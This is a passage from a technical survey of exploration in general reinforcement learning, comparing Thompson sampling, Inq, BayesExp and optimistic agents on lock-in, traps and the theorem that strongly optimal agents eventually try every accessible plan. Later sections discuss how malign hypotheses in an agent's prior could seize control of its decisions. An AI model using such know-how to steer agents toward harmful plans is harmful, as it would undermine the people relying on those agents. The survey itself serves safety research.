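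Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step could make Thompson sampling strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function, but they do not prove it. In the example, an agent that redrew in the second state would almost always draw ν_∞ and turn back. If one of the other worlds were true instead, the agent would have to draw one of them twice in a row to find the better state. Those worlds have a combined weight of 0.001, so this happens once in a million attempts. The assumptions about discounting probably matter because a growing horizon makes ever longer paths worth trying, and an agent that redraws at every step may never complete them.

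*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, an agent proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal that also avoids commitment. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to maximise expected information. At each step, it takes the next action of an m-step expedition with a probability that falls as the expected information falls and never exceeds 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a ten-step expedition the cap is 1 in 1,100, and Inq has to make this choice ten times, so it completes the expedition with a probability of at most about 4 × 10^−31 unless its other choices happen to match. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but argue that if an agent were locked into long expeditions, the value of its policy would plummet infinitely often.

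### Rules for drawing again

*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes choosing how long to keep a sample as a trade-off between using an up-to-date posterior and following a consistent policy under a slightly outdated one. Ortega and Braun redraw at every step, and Leike and colleagues redraw after each effective horizon. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues redraw depending on how much new data has arrived (*Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, 2017). Xu, Dong and Van Roy redraw at random moments (*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, 2022).

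| Rule | Setting | Guarantee | How long one draw keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step (Ortega and Braun) | Finite class, any dependence on the past, plus the stability and consistency conditions | With probability one, the action probabilities converge to those of the true hypothesis's policy | One step, or 1/(1 − w) steps on average counting repeat draws of a hypothesis with weight w |
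| Effective horizon (Leike and colleagues) | Countable class containing the truth, any dependence on the past | The expected shortfall goes to 0, at least at the steps where the agent draws | 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 |
| New data (Ouyang and colleagues) | Finite Markov decision processes without traps, known costs | Bayesian regret of order H·S·√(A·T), up to logarithms | At most one step longer than the previous draw |
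| Random moments (Xu and colleagues) | Markov decision processes that never restart, with finitely many states for the bound | Bayesian regret of order τ·S·√(A·T), up to logarithms | Random, with a mean of 100 steps if the chance of redrawing is 0.01 per step |

In the last two rows, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of steps. H is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect total cost, and τ is the time needed to estimate any policy's average reward accurately.

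Bayesian regret averages the agent's loss over worlds drawn from its own prior. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a simpler case, in which the world restarts after a fixed number of steps and the agent draws one model per episode. Such proofs rely on the true model and the sampled model having the same probability distribution given the data so far. The maximum expected reward is therefore the same, on average, under both models. The agent loses only when its policy earns less than the sampled model predicted, and this shortfall gives it evidence about the world.

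These guarantees are weak for a world with low prior probability. Because regret in an episode can't be negative, the regret in a world of prior weight 0.01 can be up to 100 times the Bayesian average. The theorems of Leike and colleagues and of Ortega and Braun hold for every world in the class, but they don't specify how long learning takes.

Under the effective-horizon rule, the agent updates its weights at every step but uses them only at the next draw, so evidence can't shorten a period. If the first percept refutes the drawn hypothesis, the agent still follows that hypothesis's policy for the other 458 steps. The policy was chosen to be best under the hypothesis, so it may do anything after an event the hypothesis ruled out.

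Ouyang and colleagues end a period when it has become one step longer than the previous one, or when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has more than doubled since the draw. The second condition ends a period as soon as the agent tries an action for the first time in a given state, because one is more than twice zero.

On the ten-step path, this rule lets the agent advance one untried action at a time. With a weight of 0.1, the agent samples the hypothesis about once in ten draws, and each time it follows the known part of the path and takes one new action. It finds the reward after roughly a hundred draws, provided its periods are long enough to cover the known part. The agent can advance through a harmful plan made of untried actions in the same way, though it gets a chance to draw another hypothesis after each new action.

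The agent draws at most √(2·S·A·T·log T) hypotheses in T steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 6 states, 2 actions and a base-2 logarithm, the limit is about 6,300 draws in 100,000 steps, so a hypothesis stays in control for at least about 16 steps on average. Over a billion steps, the average is at least about 1,180. Hypotheses drawn later therefore tend to stay in control longer.

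A period's length depends on what happens during it, and therefore on which model the agent drew, so the proof cannot directly use the equality between sampled and true models. Ouyang and colleagues instead use the limit on growth to bound the period's length by the previous period's length plus one, which is already fixed when the agent draws the model. An earlier method, Lazy PSRL, used only the doubling rule, and its published proof contained an error.

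Ouyang and colleagues also compared their method with Lazy PSRL in 500 simulated runs of 100,000 steps on RiverSwim, where an agent moves along a chain of six states. Swimming left always succeeds and costs 0.8 per step at the left end. Swimming right can fail and costs 1 per step until the agent reaches the right end, where it costs nothing. The best policy therefore needs several moves to the right at the higher cost. Their method had much lower regret than Lazy PSRL, which they attribute to the limit on episode growth.

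A third Thompson-sampling method sampled a new hypothesis whenever the agent returned to one chosen state. It did slightly better than the paper's own method when that was the leftmost state and much worse when it was the third, and an agent in an unknown environment couldn't tell which state to choose.

The guarantee doesn't cover the kind of lock-in that a dogmatic prior produces, because it requires every model in the prior to be "weakly communicating". This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it leaves for good under any policy. The hypothesis η predicts a punishment the agent can't escape, so the prior can't contain it. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the rule to countably infinite state spaces, where the length of a period again depends on how the process unfolds.

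Xu and colleagues object that visit counts are unsuitable for environments with high-dimensional state spaces. If an agent almost never sees the same state twice, nearly every step is a first visit, so the doubling rule redraws the hypothesis at nearly every step. Random redrawing needs no counts, and *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* reports simulations in which it works in such spaces while traditional algorithms fail.

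*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a random schedule for policy updates in a related Bayesian method. After each step, the current period continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. According to the paper, updating the policy at every step takes too much computation, while long fixed periods delay the use of new data. At γ = 0.99, a period lasts 100 steps on average. Half of all periods end within 69 steps, and about one in a hundred outlasts the effective horizon of 459 steps.

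With this schedule, the expected total reward during a period equals the discounted reward, because the period is still running k steps after the draw with probability γ^k. A policy with the highest discounted value therefore also earns the most expected reward per period.

A fixed period lacks this property, which caused the failure in the earlier switch example. There the false hypothesis ρ caused losses late in each period, where discounting made them look negligible, but the agent always stayed with ρ long enough to suffer them. With γ = 0.5 and random redrawing, a draw of ρ made when the agent turns right has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of lasting until the agent reaches the switch, 12 steps later. The agent will soon draw μ on the way, press the switch and refute ρ.

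### Two gridworld experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tests Thompson sampling alongside other general agents in a simulated 10 × 10 maze, where the agent senses only whether the four neighbouring tiles are walls. The agent loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile contains a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. The agent is given the layout but not the dispenser's position. It has one hypothesis for each possible tile, all with equal prior weight, and starts in the top left corner.

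Both agents planned with ρUCT, which estimates the value of actions by simulating random futures. Aslanides and colleagues used 600 simulations per decision and a planning horizon of 6 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon was 459 steps, but planning that far ahead required too much computation. They therefore let each sampled hypothesis control the agent for only the 6 steps of the planning horizon.

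Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling had a low average reward with high variance and did worse than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons:

- Under every hypothesis, the best policy is to walk to one tile and wait there for the rest of the period. This wastes time, because a single unrewarded step on the tile already cuts the hypothesis's relative weight to a quarter.
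- If the drawn hypothesis puts the dispenser more than 6 steps away, the planner can't see the reward and does nothing useful. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because the mixture gives more and more weight to tiles it hasn't visited.

Thompson sampling needs less computation than an agent that plans with all the hypotheses, because it plans with only one. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10 steps.

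Cohen and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with the same number of runs and the same planner settings, comparing Thompson sampling with Inq and BayesExp. The three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson sampling agent moves at random when it samples a hypothesis that places the dispenser beyond its planning horizon, while the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles.

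The size of the grid makes this explanation plausible. Without walls, 28 tiles lie within 6 steps of the starting corner. The agent's first draw places the dispenser farther away 72% of the time in the small grid and 93% of the time in the large one. The experiments therefore mostly measure how Thompson sampling performs when the planner can't plan far enough ahead to follow the drawn hypothesis. They also don't test the main benefit of commitment, because the agent learns something immediately from each new tile and no reward requires following a long uninformative path.

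## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

In the maze experiments, the agent lost some points and a few steps when a test failed, and could then walk on to another tile. But many real mistakes are permanent. A trap is a situation from which an agent can never regain its earlier level of reward. A robot that falls down a stairwell and breaks is in a trap, and so is an agent that has pulled the false lever.

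Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because the shortfall does not include earlier losses. No policy can earn the broken robot any reward, so the robot counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality "has to be taken with a grain of salt" for this reason. They add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. Their regret bound does include earlier losses, but it needs the recoverability assumption, which rules out traps.

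### The lock-in example reversed

In the two-hypothesis example, Thompson sampling freed the agent because the dogmatic hypothesis η was false and its rival μ was true. If η is true, the same draw of μ ruins the agent:

| Agent | Rewards if μ is true | Rewards if η is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 at every step | 0.5 at every step |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 for about 46,000 steps on average, then 0.9 | 0.5 for about 46,000 steps on average, then 0 |

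As with the false lever, the sampling agent learns of its mistake too late. Its shortfall is about 0.005 at each draw before the disobedience and 0 afterwards, so the optimality theorem holds in both worlds.

A cleverer way of choosing actions would not avoid the problem. Until it disobeys, an agent sees the same things in both worlds, so the probability q that it ever disobeys must be the same in both. In the long run, the agent loses 0.4 · (1 − q) per step on average if μ is true and 0.5 · q if η is true. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds must have q = 1, so it is certain to ruin itself if η is true. An agent that tosses a weighted coin once and disobeys with probability 4/9 loses about 0.22 per step on average in either world, but it is optimal in neither.

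### Why an optimal agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues (2020) extend this conflict from two hypotheses to the class of all computable environments. They prove that an agent that is optimal in all of these environments eventually tries every course of action that keeps being available.

The proof needs an assumption about the true world, called No Heaven: the value of the agent's policy must not approach 1, the highest value possible. Occasional rewards of 1 are allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every other reward is 0.5, a single reward of 1 raises the value only to 0.505, and even a run of 459 such rewards raises it only to 0.995. The assumption excludes worlds where the agent can get nearly maximal reward forever and so would have nothing to gain from trying anything else.

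The central lemma, "Try Everything", is about contexts, which are sets of histories that a program can recognise, such as all those in which a delivery robot is at the top of a staircase. For any context that occurs infinitely often, any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability one, follow that policy from that context for m steps in a row infinitely often.

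To see why, suppose the robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs but rolls forward from there only ten times. Consider a hypothesis ν that matches the true world until the robot rolls forward for the eleventh time, and then predicts a reward of 1 at every later step. If the true world is computable, so is ν, and the agent has to be optimal in ν as well. At every later visit to the stairs, the best attainable value under ν is 1. But the robot never rolls forward again, so it would experience the same things in ν as in the true world, where its value never exceeds, say, 0.6. Its shortfall under ν is then at least 0.4 at infinitely many visits, so the agent is not strongly optimal. The same argument rules out any other finite number of attempts.

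Since the robot rolls one step forward infinitely often, it is also infinitely often one step away from completing a two-step run. Another hypothesis matches the true world until the robot completes one more two-step run, and then predicts maximal reward forever. The robot must therefore complete two-step runs infinitely often too, and the same reasoning extends this to runs of any length m.

The proof does not depend on the prior probability of ν. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be constantly missing out on a huge benefit. A strongly optimal agent would have to test this by jumping, and repeat the test for as long as it was able to.

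### Destruction or incapacity

The lemma leads directly to the main theorem. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, followed for k steps from some recurring context, causes the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. Otherwise, they say the event becomes inaccessible.

If the event stays accessible, a strongly optimal agent makes infinitely many separate attempts of this kind. The chance that the event has not happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Therefore, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

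The theorem's name, "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat", comes from applying it to the event that the agent is destroyed. The theorem holds for any definition of destruction, such as receiving zero reward forever or receiving percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. An agent that is never destroyed must at some point become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself would have lost much of its ability.

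"Incapacitated" is too strong for some of the cases the theorem covers. If someone puts a locked gate across the stairs, the robot can no longer fall down them, but it can still do almost everything else. An event also counts as inaccessible if its probability shrinks toward zero as attempts continue, because no fixed ε then applies. For example, if the nth attempt destroys the agent with probability 1/(n + 1)², the agent has an even chance of surviving infinitely many attempts, even though nobody has restricted it.

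The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent finds every treasure that stays accessible. But the theorem does not determine the order of events, so the agent may break itself on the stairs first and find nothing afterwards.

### The weak version

Weak optimality limits only the share of steps that an agent spends on bad mistakes. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove the weak version of their result only for a context that occurs regularly, meaning that the context's share of all steps stays above some positive number. Every hundredth step is a regular context, but the sequence of steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is not. The corresponding theorem is that, for a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Such an agent may therefore survive a danger that it can reach only more and more rarely.

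The published proof has a gap for longer runs. Weak optimality forces the robot to roll one step forward from the stairs infinitely often, but it may do so more and more rarely. It is then not regularly one step down, and it can turn back each time without affecting its average. The proof shows that the agent cannot regularly stand one step from completing a run and turn back, but this does not imply the proof's next claim, that the agent does so only finitely often.

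The conclusion still holds if maximal reward at the end of the run would be worth more than what the agent already gets, because the agent then has a large shortfall at the top of the stairs, which is a regular context. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.5 and no reward during the run, this covers runs of up to 68 steps, since 0.99^68 is about 0.505. Weak optimality seems to let the agent abandon every longer run. A weakly optimal agent may therefore never fall into a trap at the end of a long, unrewarding path.

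### Does the result cover Thompson sampling?

Neither theorem directly applies to Thompson sampling, which is not strongly optimal and may not be weakly optimal. But Cohen and colleagues state in passing that Thompson sampling satisfies the "Try Everything" lemma, whether or not a heaven is accessible.

A direct argument supports most of this claim for Thompson sampling. Let ν again be the hypothesis that one more run of some policy brings maximal reward forever. The odds of ν against the true hypothesis don't change until the agent completes that run, so the weight of ν stays above some positive number. The agent therefore keeps drawing ν until, on one of those draws, it completes the run. If no reward follows, ν is refuted, but the same argument applies to the hypothesis that the next run will bring the reward, which is still untested.

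This argument also covers contexts that recur at irregular intervals. If the context occurs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent has roughly the same chance of following ν at each of them, and it will do so infinitely often. When a run extends over two sampling periods, the agent may have to draw ν twice in a row. If ν has a weight of 0.001, the chance of this is one in a million, but it does not shrink over time.

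The argument assumes that the class contains the promise ν and that drawing ν makes the run worthwhile. The class of all computable environments always contains ν, but a short list of hand-written models may not, and then the agent may never try the action. With the numbers above, the run is not worthwhile if ν promises reward only after 69 unrewarded steps, because that is worth less than the 0.5 the agent already gets. An agent that draws such a ν stays where it is.

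For longer runs, commitment gives the agent another route, because it follows the policy of the hypothesis it drew until the next draw, even if that hypothesis has since been refuted. Some hypotheses predict a reward of 1 at every step of the run, even after earlier steps gave no reward, so the first unrewarded step refutes them. Shorter tests can also refute these hypotheses before the agent ever draws them. A proof for long runs would therefore have to show that these hypotheses keep enough weight, and Cohen and colleagues' remark does not show this.

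### What this means for deceptive hypotheses

If the agent can receive only finitely many different percepts, any m-step plan that a deceptive hypothesis recommends is a finite table of responses. A program can store that table, so the plan is one of the computable policies that the lemma covers. An agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments will eventually carry out the plan if the occasion for it keeps recurring, even if the agent gives the deceptive hypothesis no weight.

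In the limit, then, a malign hypothesis cannot make such an agent do anything it would not have done anyway. But its weight affects how soon and how often the agent carries out a harmful plan. Suppose a Thompson-sampling agent takes one step per second and draws a hypothesis every 459 steps. If the hypotheses that recommend a harmful plan have a combined weight of 2^−50, the agent first draws one of them after about 16 billion years on average. If a malign hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 recommends the same plan, the average wait is about five days.

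The theorems cannot distinguish between these two cases because they only apply over unlimited time. They are good evidence that asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard for an agent in a dangerous world, but weak evidence that any particular agent will destroy itself within a period that matters in practice.

### Agents that explore for information

BayesExp and Inq explore to learn, even when no hypothesis predicts a reward. Both use expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its weights to change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later weights and the current ones.

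In Leike's description, BayesExp explores when the most information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon exceeds a threshold ε_t, which falls towards 0. It then follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn. For example, with a prior entropy of 10 nats, the agent can expect at most 1,000 exploration phases with an expected gain above 0.01 nats each. Exploration therefore takes up a vanishing share of its time, and between phases it predicts the results of all policies well. This makes BayesExp weakly optimal, provided that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

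Inq explores at random moments instead. Cohen and colleagues set the probability of following an expedition to its expected information gain times a constant, up to a cap for each expedition. Inq may also continue expeditions it began earlier, because otherwise it could never complete a long one.

The strong theorem covers Inq, and the weak one covers BayesExp. Neither agent can exclude the hypothesis that one more try brings maximal reward, so both can always learn something from another try. Unlike Thompson sampling, they are also indifferent to whether a hypothesis predicts gain or ruin. They would pull a lever that every hypothesis predicts to be harmful, as long as the hypotheses disagreed about how harmful.

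In the false lever example, the promise has a weight of 0.001, and pulling the lever settles the question. The expected information gain is

−0.001 · ln 0.001 − 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0079 nats

If ε_t is 1/t, BayesExp starts exploring at step 127 and pulls the lever while exploring. If Inq's constant is 1, one-step expeditions alone give it a 0.8% chance of pulling the lever at each step, so it does so within about 126 steps on average. A Thompson-sampling agent that samples a new hypothesis every 459 steps takes 459,000 steps on average. All three agents lose every reward after the pull, but in this example BayesExp and Inq pull the lever several thousand times sooner, because they seek information and don't need to first sample the hypothesis that pulling it leads to reward.

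### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent escapes the theorems because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Under hypothesis ν_i, action 1 pays 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards, and under ν_∞ it always pays 0. The prior weight of ν_∞ is ½, and that of each ν_i is

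1 / (2 · (i + 1) · (i + 2))

so ν_0, under which action 1 pays from the start, has a weight of ¼. At step 0, trying action 1 once and then going back to action 0 if it fails is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent explores.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This refutes every ν_i with i up to 100, and the weight of ν_∞ rises to 102/103. Any policy that tries action 1 again is then worth at most

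102/103 · 0.9 · 0.5 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The weights don't change while the agent takes action 0, so it never tries action 1 again. The same calculation shows that any failed attempt from step 9 onwards is the agent's last. If ν_1000 is true, the agent loses 0.5 at every step from step 1,000 onwards, a possibility to which it gave little weight.

A Thompson-sampling agent would find the reward eventually. With ε_t fixed at 0.01, it draws a new hypothesis every 44 steps. After a failure at step t, it tries again at around step 50t, so a failure at step 100 leads to another attempt at around step 5,000. If that attempt also fails, the agent loses up to 22 units of reward, because it keeps taking action 1 until the next draw.

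Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what their theorems imply for agents that never stop. In this example, exploring only loses the agent some reward, and the case for stopping would be stronger if a failed attempt could destroy it. But the same calculation keeps an agent with a dogmatic prior obedient forever, so whether stopping is reasonable depends on the agent's prior weights.

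## Optimistic exploration compared with Thompson sampling

A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once further tests no longer seem worthwhile under its prior, while Thompson sampling keeps exploring through its random draws. An optimistic agent explores without randomness and largely ignores the weights on its hypotheses. It computes the highest value that any policy could reach under each hypothesis the data have not excluded, then acts on the hypothesis for which this value is greatest. The agent collects the reward if that hypothesis is true. Otherwise the reward does not arrive, and the agent can drop the hypothesis and try the next.

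Most learning algorithms with proven efficiency rely on optimistic exploration, as Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) observe in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. These algorithms usually assume that the environment is a Markov decision process. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) drop that assumption in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*.

### An optimistic agent for general environments

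Their simplest agent has a finite class of deterministic hypotheses, each of which predicts exactly one percept after any history and action. It works as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses that agree with all the data, find the one under which some policy reaches the highest value.
2. Follow that policy until a percept contradicts the hypothesis.
3. Discard every hypothesis that the data contradict, and return to step 1.

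A finite class allows only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent acts exactly optimally, even if it follows a false hypothesis forever. Every percept matches the hypothesis's prediction, so the agent earns the predicted value. That value is at least as high as the best attainable in the true world, because the true hypothesis was also among the candidates.

The same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's shortfall is at most 0.01 if the next 459 steps go as the hypothesis predicts. A larger shortfall is therefore possible only in the 459 steps before a contradiction. With ten hypotheses there are at most nine contradictions, so at most 9 × 459 = 4,131 steps have a shortfall above 0.01. With 1,000 hypotheses the limit is about 459,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the prior weights.

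In general the bound must grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses, so it is weak for large classes. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) improve it in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* by building hypotheses from "laws". A law predicts only some features of the next percept, and a hypothesis is a set of compatible laws that together predict the whole percept. Suppose there are 20 levers, and each always gives reward 1 or always gives reward 0. The class has 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, but only 40 laws, two for each lever. A complete hypothesis uses 20 of these laws, so there are at most 20 false laws to refute. The bound falls from about 481 million steps to 9,180.

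Like the theorems on Thompson sampling, these bounds don't count losses from traps. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy them by destroying itself.

When percepts are random, the data may never contradict a false hypothesis outright. A second agent therefore discards a hypothesis ν for good once

ν(h) / (highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives to h)

falls below a threshold z. It also chooses the most favourable hypothesis afresh at every step. With M hypotheses, the agent discards the true one with probability at most z · (M − 1). If it keeps the true one, then for any ε the shortfall eventually falls below ε and stays there.

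With 101 hypotheses and z = 0.0001, the risk of discarding the truth is at most 1%. A lower threshold reduces this risk, but the agent then takes longer to reject false hypotheses that predict high rewards. In the earlier example, where the true chance of a reward was 0.5 and a false hypothesis put it at 0.9, each observation gave on average about 0.51 nats of evidence against it. The agent needs about 18 such observations to reach a threshold of 0.0001, and about 9 to reach 0.01.

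Choosing again at every step also solves the switch example, in which Thompson sampling loses reward forever. The optimistic agent follows the false hypothesis ρ to the right, as a Thompson-sampling agent does when it draws ρ. But once it is next to the switch, the true hypothesis μ predicts a reward of 1 for pressing, while ρ predicts at most 0.5, so the agent presses the switch, receives 1 and discards ρ.

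Permanently excluding a model can lower reward when the class does not contain the truth. In the self-defeating case of Dai and colleagues, where the true mean rewards of arms 1 and 2 are 1.3 and 1.1, Thompson sampling loses about 0.07 per step. An optimistic agent could start with either model, A or B, because each predicts a best reward of 2. If it starts with A, it plays arm 1, and each play adds 0.2 nats of evidence for B. With a threshold of z = 0.0001, it discards A after about 46 plays, then plays arm 2 for ever and loses 0.2 per step. If it starts with B, it soon discards B and ends up on the better arm.

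### Infinite classes

With infinitely many hypotheses, an optimist can keep acting on false ones forever. In the class described earlier, action 0 always pays 0.5, while under ν_i action 1 pays 0 before step i and 1 from then on. Suppose ν_∞ is true, so action 1 never pays. At step t, hypothesis ν_t still agrees with all the data and predicts that action 1 will pay 1 from now on. The optimist therefore takes action 1 at every step and never earns anything. The Bayes-optimal agent soon stops taking action 1, and Thompson sampling takes it less and less often because the remaining hypotheses under which action 1 eventually pays have less and less weight.

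Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 remedy is to grow the hypothesis class slowly. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and adds the next one from a list only when the number of past disagreements is below a budget N(t). A disagreement is a step at which the current hypotheses predict different values for the chosen action. The budget grows without limit, so every hypothesis is eventually added. For deterministic hypotheses, the agent is weakly optimal if N(t)/t goes to 0 and the number of hypotheses added also stays within the budget. The proof covers agents that maximize only the next reward.

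A faster-growing budget reduces early losses but increases late ones. Suppose each false hypothesis causes one failed trial and the truth is number 1,000 on the list. With a budget of √t, the agent reaches the truth after about a million steps and wastes about 1,000 of them on failed trials. With a budget of ln t, it wastes far fewer steps in the long run but needs about 10^434 steps to reach the truth. For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter have no bound on how long the agent stays uncertain after each addition, so they cannot guarantee that its share of mistakes goes to 0.

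Lattimore and Hutter prove that, over all deterministic computable environments, no agent is strongly optimal under a reasonable discount function and no computable agent is even weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues note that the first result applies only to deterministic policies, such as the optimist's. Inq, the information-seeking agent of Cohen and colleagues, avoids that limit by exploring at random.

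Optimism has an advantage for classes with continuous parameters, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The optimality proof for Thompson sampling does not cover these classes, but Sunehag and Hutter extend their guarantee for optimistic agents to those in which a finite number of hypotheses can closely approximate all the others.

### Threats and promises under four rules

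The false threat in the two-hypothesis example has a weight of 0.99, and the false promise in the lever example has a weight of 0.001. The table shows what four agents do in each example with a discount factor of 0.99. The pessimist chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

| Agent | False threat, weight 0.99 (obeying pays 0.5, deviating pays 0.9) | False promise, weight 0.001 (staying pays 0.5, pulling ends all reward) |
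|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Obeys for ever and earns 0.5 | Never pulls and earns 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | Deviates after about 46,000 steps on average, then earns 0.9 | Pulls after about 459,000 steps on average, then earns 0 |
| Optimist | Deviates at the first step and earns 0.9 | Pulls at the first step and earns 0 |
| Pessimist | Obeys for ever and earns 0.5 | Never pulls and earns 0.5 |

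The decisions in the two columns are almost the same. They differ mainly in which hypothesis is true, and the agent has no evidence about that until it acts. An optimistic agent that acts against every such dogma must therefore also pull every such lever.

The optimistic and pessimistic agents both ignore the hypotheses' weights. Waiting doesn't make the optimistic agent more cautious, because the data before the pull fit both hypotheses equally well. The likelihood ratio of the hypothesis that predicts a high reward therefore stays at 1, and no threshold excludes it.

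An optimist could instead discard hypotheses whose posterior weight is too low. A cut-off at 0.005 would give the best result in both columns, because it removes the false promise and keeps the true hypothesis in the first column. This works only because the weights happen to fall on the right sides of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, the optimist would obey the dogma forever.

If an optimistic agent can recover from a failed trial, it loses very little reward to each false hypothesis, since a single contradiction rules the hypothesis out. Suppose there are 1,000 levers, each with its own false hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 at the next step, and the safe reward is 0.5. The optimist pulls all the levers in the first 1,000 steps and loses 500 units of reward. Its total loss depends on how many distinct hypotheses predict more reward than the true environment offers. If a designer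 splits the same total weight among a million levers, the optimist makes a million failed trials before it settles on the safe reward. A Thompson-sampling agent would still spend no more than about one period in 1,000 on the levers.

Malign hypotheses could gain control of an optimist more easily than of a Thompson-sampling agent. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million controls about one period in a million under Thompson sampling, but it controls every period under optimism if it fits the data and predicts slightly more reward than its rivals. Because any margin is enough, the extra reward can lie far in the future, and the hypothesis can predict accurately and keep control until the decision that its creators want to influence. A designer who lists a few hypotheses by hand may avoid this problem, but the class of all computable hypotheses contains many that would meet these conditions.

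### An arm that is best in no world

Both Thompson sampling and this form of optimism have trouble with an action that is good under every hypothesis but best under none. The slot-machine example of Leike and colleagues has n = 1,000 equally likely worlds. Arm 1 pays 0.995 in every world, one other arm, different in each world, pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that tries the unknown arms one by one is equally likely to find the good one on each of the 1,000 attempts. The search therefore has the value

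(1/n) · (1 + γ + γ² + ... + γ^(n−1)) = (1 − γ^n) / (n · (1 − γ)) ≈ 0.1

Arm 1 is worth 0.995, so the Bayes-optimal agent plays it for ever. It would do so even if arm 1 paid only 0.11.

An optimist never plays arm 1, because each of the 1,000 hypotheses has a best value of 1, which is more than 0.995. It follows the hypotheses in the order of its list, and a reward of 0 refutes each false one on the first play. The optimist makes 499.5 plays without reward on average, and 999 in the worst case. A Thompson-sampling agent that redraws after each failure does equally well on average, but follows the hypotheses in a random order. If it instead keeps each draw for the full 459 steps and plays the same arm throughout, it goes about 229,000 steps without reward on average.

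Searching is worthwhile for a sufficiently patient agent, because the Bayes-optimal agent goes on losing 0.005 per step. Without discounting, the optimist's total reward catches up with the Bayes-optimal agent's after about 100,000 steps. The committed Thompson-sampling agent takes about 46 million steps to catch up.

### Optimism over whole beliefs

An optimistic agent can avoid the search if it compares mixtures instead of single hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent with a finite set of mixtures that follows the policy with the highest value under any one of them. This agent is Bayes-optimal and plays arm 1 if the set contains only the uniform mixture of the 1,000 worlds, but it searches if the set contains each world separately.

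The optimistic agent's shortfall provably goes to 0 with probability one if two conditions hold. First, every mixture must give each history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the truth gives it, which holds if the mixture contains the truth. Second, at every step from some point on, the best value under at least one mixture must be at least as high as the true best value. A dogmatic prior violates the second condition, but the agent needs only one mixture that satisfies it. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose one mixture gives the true hypothesis μ a weight of 0.6. Deviating is then worth 0.54 under that mixture, compared with 0.5 for obeying, so the agent deviates however many dogmatic mixtures the set also contains. Similarly, one reckless mixture is enough to make it pull a false lever.

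A designer can also satisfy the second condition by deliberately adding a false hypothesis that predicts a high reward. Sunehag and Hutter describe a row of six positions. The agent starts at the left end, where it receives 0 per step. The next four positions give a reward of −1, and the last gives either +1 or −1. Suppose the two possibilities have equal weight and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking to the end, and back again if the reward there is −1, then has a total discounted value of about −1.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays where it is. If the designer adds a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 under which the last position gives 24, the walk has a positive value, so the agent walks to the end and learns which of the original hypotheses is true. The deceptive hypothesis is useful here only because the designer knows that the agent can survive the walk.

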